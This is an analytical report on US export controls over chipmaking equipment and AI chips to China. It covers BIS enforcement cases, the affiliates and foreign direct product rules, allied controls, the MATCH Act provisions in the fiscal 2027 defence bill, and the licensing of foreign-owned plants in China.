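Cadence, one of the main American suppliers of chip-design software, sold to a customer called Central South CAD Center. That name was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, the listed builder of the Tianhe-2 supercomputer. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" who its customer was, because it was aware of circumstances that should have led it to investigate further.

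Cadence's legal team eventually identified the warning signs and worked to end the relationship, but the company then exported to an associated organisation. BIS treated those later exports as a breach of General Prohibition 10, which forbids dealing in goods while knowing of a violation. Cadence admitted to conduct that included 61 violations and pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case.

Of the three cases, this one is closest to the problem of proof under section 744.23, because BIS had to infer knowledge from circumstances, although the hidden fact here was the customer's identity. Proving that a company should have realised what a plant makes could be harder, since a false name usually leaves traces in addresses, contacts and payments, while a plant's real name and address can't be used to work out the node. Either way, the company's own files can supply the evidence, because it can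 hardly deny having noticed a warning sign that its lawyers wrote down.

**Exyte**, a German engineering company, designs and builds chip plants. Its Shanghai subsidiary arranged for suppliers in China to deliver flowmeters, pressure sensors and similar devices for a plant that SMIC's Beijing company was building. The devices were all classified EAR99 and were worth about $2.85 million in total. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH* charges Exyte with causing or aiding 13 unlicensed transfers between March 2021 and March 2022.

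The subsidiary knew who would receive the goods and what they were for, but it did not understand that US law could apply to a sale by a Chinese distributor to a Chinese customer. Exyte still had to pay a penalty, even though it reported the transfers itself. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke points out that Exyte paid even though the goods were low-level and the distributors were remote from the parent company.

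BIS had to prove little here beyond the deliveries and the buyer's name. Under section 744.23, it would also have had to show that the plant was, or would become, an advanced one, and that Exyte knew this. SMIC's Beijing operation was known for chips at 28 nanometres and above, so the any-item rule might not have applied even if it had existed at the time.

**Applied Materials** builds ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into wafers, in Gloucester, Massachusetts. It had shipped them to SMIC for years without a licence. In 2020, expecting new restrictions, it planned to move part of the assembly and testing to South Korea, and the letter of 25 September made the plan urgent. The next day a manager wrote that the company needed to go into "hyper drive" on Korea.

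Workers in Gloucester partly built each machine after SMIC ordered it, then shipped it to Korea with nearly all the remaining parts. Staff there finished and tested it before sending it to China. Applied's compliance software blocked shipments to SMIC automatically, but staff could override the block if the Korean work met a checklist for "substantial transformation", the customs test that BIS later rejected. SMIC pressed for delivery because a lack of implanters was delaying the expansion of one of its plants.

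The 56 charges cover 54 shipments and two attempts, together worth about $126 million. Only the first attempt, in November 2020, was based on the letter, because BIS added SMIC to the Entity List the following month. Nobody disputed where the machines were going, but BIS had to show that they were still American products, and it used the orders, parts shipments and assembly records as evidence.

It is less clear how far Applied meant to break the rules. *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that BIS cited evidence of active evasion. But the order repeatedly attributes the scheme to a mistaken reading of the law, as Applied Materials (2026) also did to investors. The penalty was still twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows. The company must also complete two audits, and it faces a three-year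 export ban if it fails to pay or to complete them. Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) added that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer worked at the company. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without action.

The Entity List suits prosecutors because the buyer's name is most of the evidence they need. A case under the chip-plant rule needs evidence about a building, its products and what the supplier knew on the day it shipped. Still, the absence of section 744.23 from these cases shows little, because the last Exyte and Applied shipments took place in 2022, before the section existed. BIS took more than three years to settle each case, and at that pace cases from the section's first months would only now be emerging.

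BIS should soon have more people to look for them. Miller & Chevalier report that it received an extra $44 million for enforcement in fiscal 2026. It has asked for a further $215 million for 2027, which would more than double the enforcement team and add specialised engineers. Some of the work will involve buyers who deliberately hide behind front companies, false statements of use and complicated ownership.

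### Subsidiaries of listed companies

While Applied was waiting for licences to supply SMIC, it kept shipping to SMIC affiliates that were not on the Entity List. BIS did not charge it for those sales, because the list covered only the companies it named. The affiliates rule of September 2025 would have extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. It added together all listed parties' holdings, including indirect ones, so it would have covered a company owned 30 percent by one listed party and 20 percent by another. The rule also counted owners on BIS's list of military end users and certain parties under Treasury sanctions.

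Applied expected it to reduce revenue by $600 million in the 2026 financial year, including lost sales of parts and services to some Chinese customers, according to Reuters' *Applied Materials flags $600 million revenue hit in 2026*.

In some cases, the rule would require an exporter to find out who owns a subsidiary rather than which chips it makes. Tracing shareholders can be difficult in China. The rule would not cover a company like Huali unless a listed party owned at least half of it, and FDD reported in April that neither Huali nor Hua Hong was under US trade sanctions.

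The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has extended its suspension of the affiliates rule through 10 January 2027, and China extended a suspension of its own to match. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce continued its suspension of controls on the 16 companies for two months from 10 November, under an understanding reached in trade talks. Unless BIS acts again, the affiliates rule will take effect when its suspension ends, so exporters with unlisted Chinese customers have a few weeks left to find out who owns those customers.

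## Foreign-made items and the controls of other supplier countries

A German chemical company can sell its own solvent to an advanced chip plant in Shanghai without a US licence, even if it knows exactly which chips the plant makes, while an American competitor needs a licence to sell the same solvent. The any-item rule in section 744.23 covers only items subject to the EAR, so it binds a foreign seller only if the product is tied to the United States, for example because it contains American parts or was made with American technology or equipment.

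### American content

The EAR cover a foreign-made product going to China if controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of its value. For a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea, the threshold is 10 percent. American content is controlled only if it would need a licence to be shipped to the same country on its own. The end-use licence requirements in part 744 are ignored when deciding this.

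Suppose a Dutch machine costs $10 million and contains $3 million of American parts, but only $1 million of those parts would need a licence for China because of their technical characteristics. The machine's controlled content is 10 percent, not 30, which keeps it below the threshold. An ordinary American seal inside the machine doesn't count as controlled content, even though the same seal would need a licence as a spare part for an advanced-node plant.

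In October 2023 BIS removed the minimum US content threshold for certain immersion lithography machines, which project the pattern through a film of water to print finer lines, when they were going to be used for advanced-node chips. The change did not apply if the exporting country had its own controls on the machine. The Netherlands took over the licensing of the ASML models concerned in September 2024, so the US requirement no longer applied to them. In December 2024 BIS also removed the threshold for many other foreign machines that contain American-made chips, with exemptions for some countries.

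### Foreign direct product rules

A product with no American parts can still be subject to the EAR because of how it was made. A product meets the usual test if it is the direct result of specified US technology or software, as a chip designed with American tools may be, or if it comes from a plant in which an essential machine is itself the result of such technology. Almost every chip plant has some American machines, so nearly all modern chips meet the second condition.

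The Bureau of Industry and Security aims each of these rules at a particular combination of goods, destinations, buyers or uses. Four matter most here:

| Rule | Foreign-made goods covered | Where or when |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers | Items made with specified US technology or equipment | For a supercomputer in a restricted country |
| Advanced chips | Chips in entry 3A090 and products containing them | Worldwide |
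| Chipmaking equipment | Selected machines in entries 3B001 and 3B002 | Going to a restricted country |
| Footnote 5 | A wider range of equipment, including many ordinary machines | A company marked Footnote 5 on the Entity List is involved |

A product that meets one of these tests is subject to the EAR, but whether it needs a licence depends on the ordinary rules. An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan is subject to the EAR even in Germany, where most buyers need no licence for it.

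The two equipment rules date from December 2024 and, unlike the older rules, also cover a machine that contains a chip from a plant using American equipment. Etching, deposition and lithography machines all have chips in their controllers, so in practice any machine on the relevant list meets the US-technology condition.

The Footnote 5 rule covers ordinary foreign-made machines that the general equipment rule leaves out, but only when they are going to the plants that concern BIS most. A South Korean company can usually sell an ordinary etching machine to a Chinese plant without a US licence, but it needs one if the plant belongs to a Footnote 5 company.

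### Which countries are exempt

BIS exempted exports from more than 30 countries from the licence requirements that go with the two equipment rules. The list, in a supplement to part 742 of the EAR, includes Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, the United Kingdom and most other members of the European Union. It leaves out South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel.

The exemption depends on the country from which the machine is exported. American toolmakers have large factories in Singapore and Malaysia, which are not exempt, so many of the machines they build there still need a US licence for export to China. The exemption helps their Dutch and Japanese competitors far more. BIS presumably exempted certain countries because it expected their governments to impose similar controls.

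The exemption removes a licence requirement that depends on what the machine is, but it may not take the machine out of the EAR. Read literally, section 744.23 might therefore still require a licence for an exempt machine if its seller knows it is going to an advanced-node plant. That reading would make the exemption nearly useless for the sales that matter most, and lawmakers now trying to bring such sales under US control evidently don't think the present rules cover them. Still, a Dutch or Japanese exporter with a large order at stake would do well to get an advisory opinion.

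### A deposition machine from two countries

In a hypothetical case, two companies build identical machines, one in the Netherlands and the other in South Korea. The machines deposit metal films one layer of atoms at a time, precisely enough to fall within entry 3B001. Controlled American content makes up 12 percent of each machine's price, and the chips in the controller come from a Taiwanese plant that uses American equipment. The buyer is a Chinese-owned plant that makes 7-nanometre chips and is not on the Entity List.

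Neither machine has enough American content to be subject to the EAR on that basis. But both contain chips made with American equipment, so both fit the description in the equipment rule.

The Korean company needs a US licence because of the type of machine and because South Korea has no exemption. Section 744.23 also applies because the machine is subject to the EAR and is going to an advanced-node plant, and BIS will normally presume denial. The Dutch company, on the usual understanding of the exemption, needs no US licence. If its machine is on the Dutch control list, it needs a licence from the Dutch government, which decides by its own standards.

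An ordinary deposition machine, in entry 3B991, gives a different pattern:

| Machine for an advanced-node plant | Made in the United States | Made in South Korea | Made in the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise machine (3B001) | US licence | US licence | Dutch licence, if listed there |
| Ordinary machine, Footnote 5 buyer | US licence | US licence | Normally none |
| Ordinary machine, any other buyer | US licence | No US licence | Normally none |

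The end-use rule is weakest in the case shown in the last row. Section 744.23 restricts ordinary American machines as strictly as advanced ones, because both would help to make advanced chips, but a foreign company may be able to supply the ordinary ones without restriction.

### Dutch, Japanese and European law

The Dutch and Japanese governments began controlling advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023, after talks with the United States. Both rely mainly on lists of controlled machines.

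Since September 2023 the Netherlands has required export licences for certain lithography and deposition machines and the related software and technology. It added the older immersion machines in September 2024 and some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. Japan listed 23 types of equipment in July 2023, covering steps such as cleaning, deposition, lithography and etching. Neither list names China, and exporters need a licence for most of the world, although Japan requires much less paperwork for exports to friendly countries.

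The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation contains a common list of controlled goods, and the Commission added more chipmaking equipment to it in late 2025. National governments decide on the licences. They can also control goods that aren't on the common list on grounds of public security, as the Netherlands did with its own list.

All these systems also have end-use powers, but they cover different end uses. Under the EU regulation, an exporter can need a licence for an unlisted item if it is meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for certain military uses in countries under an arms embargo. Europe's embargo on China is a political declaration from 1989, and it is debatable whether it counts as an arms embargo under the regulation. Japan has comparable powers for weapons and military uses, and widened them in October 2025.

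The Japanese or Dutch government could perhaps interpret a military end-use test broadly enough to cover a plant that supplies the Chinese army. But these laws do not require a licence for every seal, solvent and filter just because a plant makes advanced chips. This matters a good deal for chemicals, because Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, and a Chinese plant has less need of an American supplier if a Japanese one can deliver.

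### Servicing and spare parts

The gap between American controls and those of the Netherlands and Japan is widest for machines already in China. The Dutch and Japanese governments let their companies service equipment in Chinese plants even when they would no longer allow the same equipment to be sold, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. ASML and Tokyo Electron, the largest Japanese toolmaker, can therefore service machines in plants known to make advanced chips, while American toolmakers cannot.

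Control lists restrict some of this work, because software, technical data or a component may have its own entry and then needs a licence. But an engineer who recalibrates a machine using ordinary tools exports very little. The EU's separate controls on technical assistance use the same weapons and military tests as its end-use powers, so they don't cover an ordinary commercial plant, however advanced its chips.

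Spare parts can be subject to US controls even when the machines they fit are not. ASML's San Diego subsidiary, Cymer, makes the lasers that provide the light in many lithography machines. An American-made laser built into a new ASML machine counts only as part of the machine's American content. But a laser that ASML sends to China as a replacement is itself an American item, even if it goes by way of the Netherlands. The any-item rule therefore applies if the laser is going to an advanced-node plant. A laser made in Japan by Cymer's competitor Gigaphoton may need no US licence.

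ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect machines affected by a servicing ban to stop working within a year. ChinaTalk itself is sceptical, because ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, and a Chinese plant could recruit them directly. Parts would be harder to replace, though there are Chinese alternatives for some, including lasers from the Beijing company RSLaser, and unauthorised copies are common in the industry.

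The effect of a servicing ban would probably differ by machine. Chinese toolmakers are close to the frontier in etching and deposition, so a plant that lost Japanese support could gradually switch to their machines, though it would lose some output. It has no comparable alternative in lithography. A ban would therefore do the most damage if it covered ASML's machines and the supply of their critical parts, and much less if it only withdrew the engineers.

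### Arguments over the gap

American toolmakers complain mainly that they lose sales while China still gets equipment elsewhere, as Applied Materials feared would happen with SMIC. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* gives this gap between US and foreign controls as one reason for the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would press other governments to copy US controls. Toolmakers also earn money from servicing equipment, which makes up as much as a quarter of some companies' income.

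The complaint is fair, but where a Japanese machine is a good substitute for an American one, the United States could also restore equal terms by relaxing its own rule. Joint controls make most sense for equipment that only American and allied companies can supply, because China could not buy it elsewhere.

Allied governments object less to the aim of these controls than to being told how to pursue it. In November 2026 the Dutch government called the US bill's reach over ASML's sales in China unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). How much business ASML could still do there depends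 on which machines and plants the final law covers, and on whether the Dutch government adopts its own version first.

Allies have refused to follow American export controls before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that the chip case is different, because talks have gone on for years and because the pipeline mattered to Europe's energy security, whereas chipmaking machines matter mostly to a few companies. However, one of those companies is the largest in the Netherlands.

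China's objection is broader. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that when lawmakers moved to put the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips into the annual defence bill in July, China's Washington embassy accused the United States of weaponising trade and warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. The MATCH Act's supporters want to disrupt Chinese chipmaking, but the embassy's point has more force for companies elsewhere that buy ordinary chips from the same Chinese manufacturers.

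### The MATCH Act in June 2026

Members of the US House of Representatives introduced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April (AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). The first version would have restricted five named Chinese chip companies and given allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls (Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*). Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reported that a later draft was milder but kept a countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion machines.

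In June Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, offered a version as an amendment to the House defence bill. The text, Baumgartner (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, depends on two definitions. A "key semiconductor manufacturing facility" is any one of these:

- a plant in a country of concern that makes advanced-node chips, unless it already exists when the law passes and stays under foreign ownership and operation;
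- any facility of certain chipmakers identified through a 2023 defence law, if US end-user or end-use controls already restricted them on 1 January 2026;
- any facility of a toolmaker with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a country of concern.

The countries of concern are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Iran, North Korea and Russia, plus any other arms-embargoed country that the Secretary of State designates.

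The second test covers the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. For them, the amendment drops the building test that BIS has used since 2022, so SMIC's old Shanghai plant would count regardless of what passed over its wafer bridge. The text also names BIS's January 2025 due diligence rule, probably because that rule's corrected DRAM thresholds cover CXMT. Hua Hong is not among the three, so its plants would count only if they made advanced chips.

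"Key chokepoint" equipment means machines and components that no country of concern makes in high volume with comparable capabilities. US officials would decide what qualifies, and would have to consider components including deep-ultraviolet light sources, certain radio-frequency generators and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place. Everything in entries 3B001 and 3B002 counts automatically, as does some lithography equipment in 3B993, with one of that entry's technical limits removed. Comparing equipment with Chinese products is a sensible way to avoid controlling machines that China can already make, but the comparison can't remove anything from the automatic list, which could go out of date as a result.

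The definition of servicing covers installation, repair, calibration, software updates, training and troubleshooting, in person or remotely, as well as passing on good maintenance practice. For example, a Dutch engineer who helps a technician in Shanghai troubleshoot a fault by video would be servicing the machine.

Within 240 days of enactment, US officials would have to certify that every allied supplier country either has countrywide controls on key equipment and presumes denial of licences for goods going to key facilities, or has other controls with the same practical effect. The Secretary of Commerce could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if allies were taking concrete steps, which would give them about ten months at most.

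After that, the Secretary would have to act on exports from the countries that had not complied:

1. apply countrywide controls to their key equipment;
2. require a licence for servicing at key facilities;
3. prohibit their exports of a much wider range of items to those facilities.

The third step would put foreign companies in nearly the same position as American ones. It would cover anything that BIS can bring under the EAR, including products with any controlled American content and products containing a chip presumed to come from American technology. Practically every modern machine fits that description. The step may still not cover the German solvent, if its maker uses no American ingredients, technology or equipment.

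BIS could also act indirectly, by forbidding American companies to sell essential components for machines going to such plants or by withdrawing the exemptions that allied countries now have. ASML could not easily ignore either measure, because its light sources come largely from San Diego. At the same time, BIS would have to write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers and component makers about the new controls and the penalties.

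A government that later adopted matching controls could have the US controls lifted, but would face them again if it weakened its own. The section would expire after five years. ChinaTalk argued that the spring versions of the bill would make the controls almost permanent and stop a president from trading them away in talks with China. The expiry date weakens that argument. Five years is a long time in chipmaking, but China's government could wait for the section to expire instead of negotiating.

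### The text of December 2026

The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee released a negotiated defence bill for fiscal 2027 on 8 December. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) describes it as a product of the committee's own bill and the version that the House passed in July. Its MATCH provisions differ from Baumgartner's amendment in several ways, to judge from Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), a South Korean newspaper report that draws on Bloomberg and Reuters:

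| | June amendment | December text, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Entries 3B001 and 3B002, some lithography machines, and anything else that meets the test | Includes ASML's immersion machines and advanced bonding tools by name |
| Deadline | 240 days for allies, with one extension of up to 60 | 150 days for the Commerce Department to issue rules |
| If allies do not align | US controls on equipment, servicing and other goods for key facilities | US controls extended to their equipment |
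| Existing foreign-owned plants in China | Exempt | Exempt from the new countrywide equipment controls |

The bonding tools are a notable addition because section 744.23 mostly doesn't cover back-end work of this kind. The tools join chips into stacks, either with heat and pressure or by fusing the copper contacts directly, and memory makers need them for high-bandwidth memory. Naming them would also involve more allies in the debate over controls, since leading suppliers include Besi in the Netherlands and Hanmi in South Korea.

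Busan Ilbo does not mention servicing, so its account does not show whether the June provision survived. It reports that McGuire, a former White House official who has pressed for broader controls, told Reuters that the equipment rules were weaker than in the original bill. If the servicing provision was dropped or narrowed, the law would restrict the equipment China can add to its plants but still let foreign engineers maintain much of the equipment already there.

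Opponents ran out of time to change the restrictions in committee. The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026) reports that Sjoerdsma planned an urgent trip to Washington in the week of 7 December to argue against them. But The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that lawmakers of both parties had hardened their positions after questioning Nvidia's chief executive about chips diverted to China, and that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had already agreed to include the three export-control bills in the defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also covers warships, forests and water projects, so few members will vote against the whole bill because of a clause on lithography.

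The bill was not yet law on 9 December 2026. The House could vote on it that week, and it would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature. If he signed it on 31 December, the Commerce Department's rules would be due by 30 May 2027.

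## Exceptions, licence review and plants owned by foreign companies

Existing foreign-owned plants in China will still depend on US licences even if the defence bill passes with its exemption for them. Samsung's plant in Xi'an makes flash memory that meets the definition of an advanced-node chip, so under section 744.23 an American company needs a licence to send it a machine, a valve or a drum of solvent. Whether the American company gets the licence depends largely on who owns the plant.

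### The few licence exceptions that apply

A licence exception is a standing permission under the EAR to ship without applying for a licence if the shipment meets set conditions. Paragraph (c) of section 744.23, as published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, allows no exceptions for supercomputers, chip plants or chip design. It allows narrow exceptions in two other cases.

The only licence exception for toolmakers' supplies is essentially the one for shipments by or for US government agencies, which will rarely help a Chinese toolmaker. More exceptions are available for chips going to companies headquartered in restricted countries, including the one for replacement parts, as the April 2024 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security shows.

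Two more exceptions cover some less powerful AI chips and powerful ones not meant for data centres, such as those in gaming graphics cards. Under the first, Notified Advanced Computing, an exporter tells BIS about a planned shipment to a restricted country. The government then has 25 days to decide whether the shipment needs a licence, according to the National Law Review. The second, Advanced Computing Authorized, covers some less sensitive destinations and transfers within a country, as EMSNow's *Correcting and Clarifying Export Controls Issued on Advanced Computing* explains. The November 2026 rule amended the part of the EAR containing these exceptions, so exporters should check the current wording.

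### Three standards of review

An exporter without an exception has to apply for a licence. Paragraph (d) gives officials a starting point for reviewing each application. They also consider the level of the technology, the customer, its compliance plans and whether the parties signed the contract before the rule changed. In each example below, an American company wants to send standard pump seals to an advanced-node plant in China.

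| Who owns the plant | Standard of review |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company | Presumption of denial |
| A Chinese company, but a Japanese seal that needs no US licence does the same job | Case by case |
| Samsung | Presumption of approval |
| A company headquartered in South Korea and half owned by a Chinese one | Presumption of approval |
| A Malaysian company | Presumption of denial |

The presumption of approval covers end users headquartered in the United States or in one of the two groups of friendly countries, unless a company from a restricted country owns a majority stake in the end user. Malaysia is in neither group, so plants in China owned by Malaysian companies get the same treatment as Chinese-owned plants, unless a substitute is available.

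The provision on foreign substitutes requires only that the foreign item perform the same function. It does not mention price, quality or whether the foreign company can supply enough. Read literally, it takes many seals, solvents and other ordinary goods out of the presumption of denial. But officials can still refuse an application after a case-by-case review, and no published figures show how often they do.

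### The January 2026 rule on AI chips

From 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would deny licence applications to export the most powerful AI chips to China. In January 2026 it moved some of these chips to case-by-case review, provided they were already on sale in the United States and stayed below limits on total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the processor and its memory.

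| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in GB/s (limit 6,500) | Eligible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X fits so closely that BIS probably chose the limits with it in mind. The applicant also has to meet conditions that include these:

- **US supply.** The exports must not delay any American customer's order for the applicant's advanced-node chips, or divert manufacturing capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
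- **Volume.** The total TPP of the model sent to China and Macau must be no more than half the total shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- **Users.** The chips must not be for military or weapons uses, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses them remotely. The applicant must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory has to check a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States.

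If Nvidia has shipped 900,000 H200s to American customers since the chip's launch, for example, it can send up to 450,000 to China and Macau. The cap thus guarantees American buyers at least two-thirds of the combined total. The cap rises with every American sale, which favours models that have been on the market longer.

The condition on manufacturing capacity is harder to apply. Nvidia's newer chips come from similar production lines in Taiwan, and when those lines are full, almost any wafer used for a Chinese order could have gone to an American one. Companies can probably meet this condition only if BIS reads it leniently.

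The new policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the White House put a 25 percent tariff on imports of the same class of chips a day before the rule took effect, with exemptions for chips used in the United States. The administration had earlier said it would allow H200 sales to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government collects its share as an import tariff.

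BIS still presumes denial for shipments from third countries and for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Alibaba therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou than for one in Frankfurt, even though American officials could inspect the German site more easily.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes the wider disagreement. Supporters of looser controls think sales help American companies compete and may keep Chinese customers reliant on them. Opponents say the sales fill gaps in what China can make. Both can be true for a while, because a Chinese company can train models on Nvidia chips while it waits for domestic ones to improve.

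### Why section 744.23 had to change too

Section 744.23 has its own review standards, so a new policy for the chips alone might not have been enough. About 1,500 H200s can meet the legal definition of a supercomputer, so a Chinese cloud company's order for servers containing several thousand also needs a licence for their end use. BIS could have refused such an order under section 744.23 even if the new chip policy allowed it. To prevent this, BIS added a matching provision on case-by-case review to that section.

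The provision was badly drafted. It applies to items "specified in" the paragraph on companies headquartered in restricted countries, and does not mention the supercomputer paragraph. An exporter can read "specified in" as referring only to a list of goods, whatever their use. But in January 2026 that list contained only the less powerful AI chips, which already qualified for case-by-case review. Read literally, the change therefore had no effect on the H200 chips that prompted it, which belong to the more powerful tier.

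BIS clearly intended otherwise. The amended policy on the chips themselves takes precedence when an application fits more than one policy, and BIS later approved large orders. The November 2026 rule probably also fixed the problem, if it returned the most powerful chips to the list.

### What BIS approved

BIS expected the January rule to add about 100 applications a year. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released BIS tables showing that companies had applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and that BIS had approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026 (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)). That is about a quarter of the chips requested, but some of the remaining applications may have been pending rather than refused.

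Nvidia received approval to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. AMD received approval to sell 75,000 each to DiDi, Kuaishou and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The repeated figure suggests a limit on how many chips each buyer can get from each supplier, so a company could double its allowance by ordering from both. Each order would supply enough chips for dozens of systems that meet the legal definition of a supercomputer.

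The tables mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped". In July 2026 Shepardson and Freifeld reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China. Nvidia later said it had stopped shipping them there despite having some licences. The approvals therefore show what BIS was willing to allow, but are weak evidence of how much computing power China gained.

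### Foreign-owned plants before 2026

Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian, and TSMC makes logic chips in Nanjing. The October 2022 rule covered advanced foreign-owned plants as well as Chinese ones. But BIS soon gave these companies temporary authorisations, and later gave them validated end-user status, which was more lasting.

Suppliers can send specified goods to a validated end user under a general authorisation, without applying for individual licences (Holland & Knight, 2024). BIS checks and approves the user once instead of reviewing each sale. From 2023, this status let a few foreign chipmakers bring most American goods, software and technology into their Chinese plants.

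On 29 August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) that it was ending the arrangement. It gave the companies 120 days after formal publication to get licences, and the status ended on 31 December. BIS said it intended to let them keep running their existing plants, but not to license more capacity or better technology.

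That is stricter than the text of section 744.23, under which Samsung still qualifies for a presumption of approval whether it wants to replace a worn-out machine or equip a new hall. BIS can lawfully refuse the second request because a presumption is only a starting point, but a supplier that read only the regulation would badly overestimate its chances of getting that licence.

### Annual licences

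Under ordinary licences, each supplier would have had to apply separately for each kind of machine or part. In September 2025 the Commerce Department instead proposed a "site license" to South Korean officials, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Escape Worst-Case as China VEU Ends* (2025). The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* reported on 30 December that Samsung and SK Hynix had received annual licences for their Chinese plants. TSMC then said that it had an annual licence for its Nanjing plant, and that licence lets suppliers ship controlled items there without licences of their own (Cao, *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China*, 2025).

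The annual licences limit quantities, so the companies have to predict a year ahead which machines and parts their plants will need. They also have to renegotiate every year. As of 9 December 2026, three weeks before their current licences were due to expire, Samsung and SK Hynix had reportedly not yet received their licences for 2027 (권 (2026), in *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민*).

It is also hard to separate running a plant from upgrading it. An expert quoted in that South Korean report said the plants need continual upgrades to bring down their costs. If a tool wears out and its maker no longer sells that model, the replacement may etch deeper holes and so allow more layers of memory. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that both companies are spending more on equipment to upgrade existing lines in China through 2027. Some of that equipment may be American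 and accepted by BIS as maintenance, and some may come from other countries.

### The Dalian expansion

SK Hynix agreed to buy the Dalian plant from Intel in 2020 as part of a $9 billion deal. In 2026 it wanted American machines to fill empty clean-room space there. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to invest about $45 billion in two flash-memory plants in Marcy, New York, and argued that more production in Dalian would help pay for them.

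Solidigm's executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). At the first meeting the officials seemed keen on the New York project, but in late October Kessler still opposed sending more American tools to upgrade or expand plants in China. The department did not formally refuse the application. The Treasury, which would have had to waive separate limits on investment in China, waited to see what Commerce did.

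Solidigm dropped the New York plan on 4 December, while it was still waiting for the licences (Reuters, *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say*, 2026). The governor's spokesperson blamed the Trump administration. One of Reuters' sources said a weaker flash-memory market also contributed, and SK Hynix had already shelved a plan to list Solidigm's shares, so the licensing delay may not have been decisive. Solidigm said it was still considering sites around the world.

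### Should foreign owners get easier treatment?

The controls aim to stop China from making advanced chips for itself, and a Korean-owned plant in China does little to help it do that. Samsung and SK Hynix have strong commercial reasons to keep their methods from Chinese competitors. If BIS cut off parts to their plants, customers would have to find a lot of memory elsewhere, and some would turn to the Chinese makers YMTC and CXMT. The United States also wants South Korean investment and cooperation, and Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that it needs both.

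However, the machines are in China, where the government could seize them in a crisis. Local engineers learn to run them and can later join a Chinese company. A plant can also be sold, as the one at Dalian was, and the buyer might not come from a friendly country. BIS also objected on commercial grounds that no American-owned plant in China had the same privilege.

BIS's compromise makes sense for existing plants. Refusing parts for machines already in China would hurt allied companies immediately and do little for US security. Licensing those plants to expand is harder to justify, because each new machine adds to what China could seize. But refusing expansion also has a drawback, since YMTC can supply some of the flash memory that Dalian does not make.

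The Solidigm talks also showed the risk of linking licences to investment. If a company can get an exception in return for a $45 billion plant in New York, other companies will offer investments of their own, and BIS will find it harder to argue that its limits are based on national security.

### Waiting times and missing figures

Part 750 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, gives the government 90 days to decide a licence application or refer it to the president. Some delays do not count towards the 90 days, such as time spent waiting for more information from the applicant.

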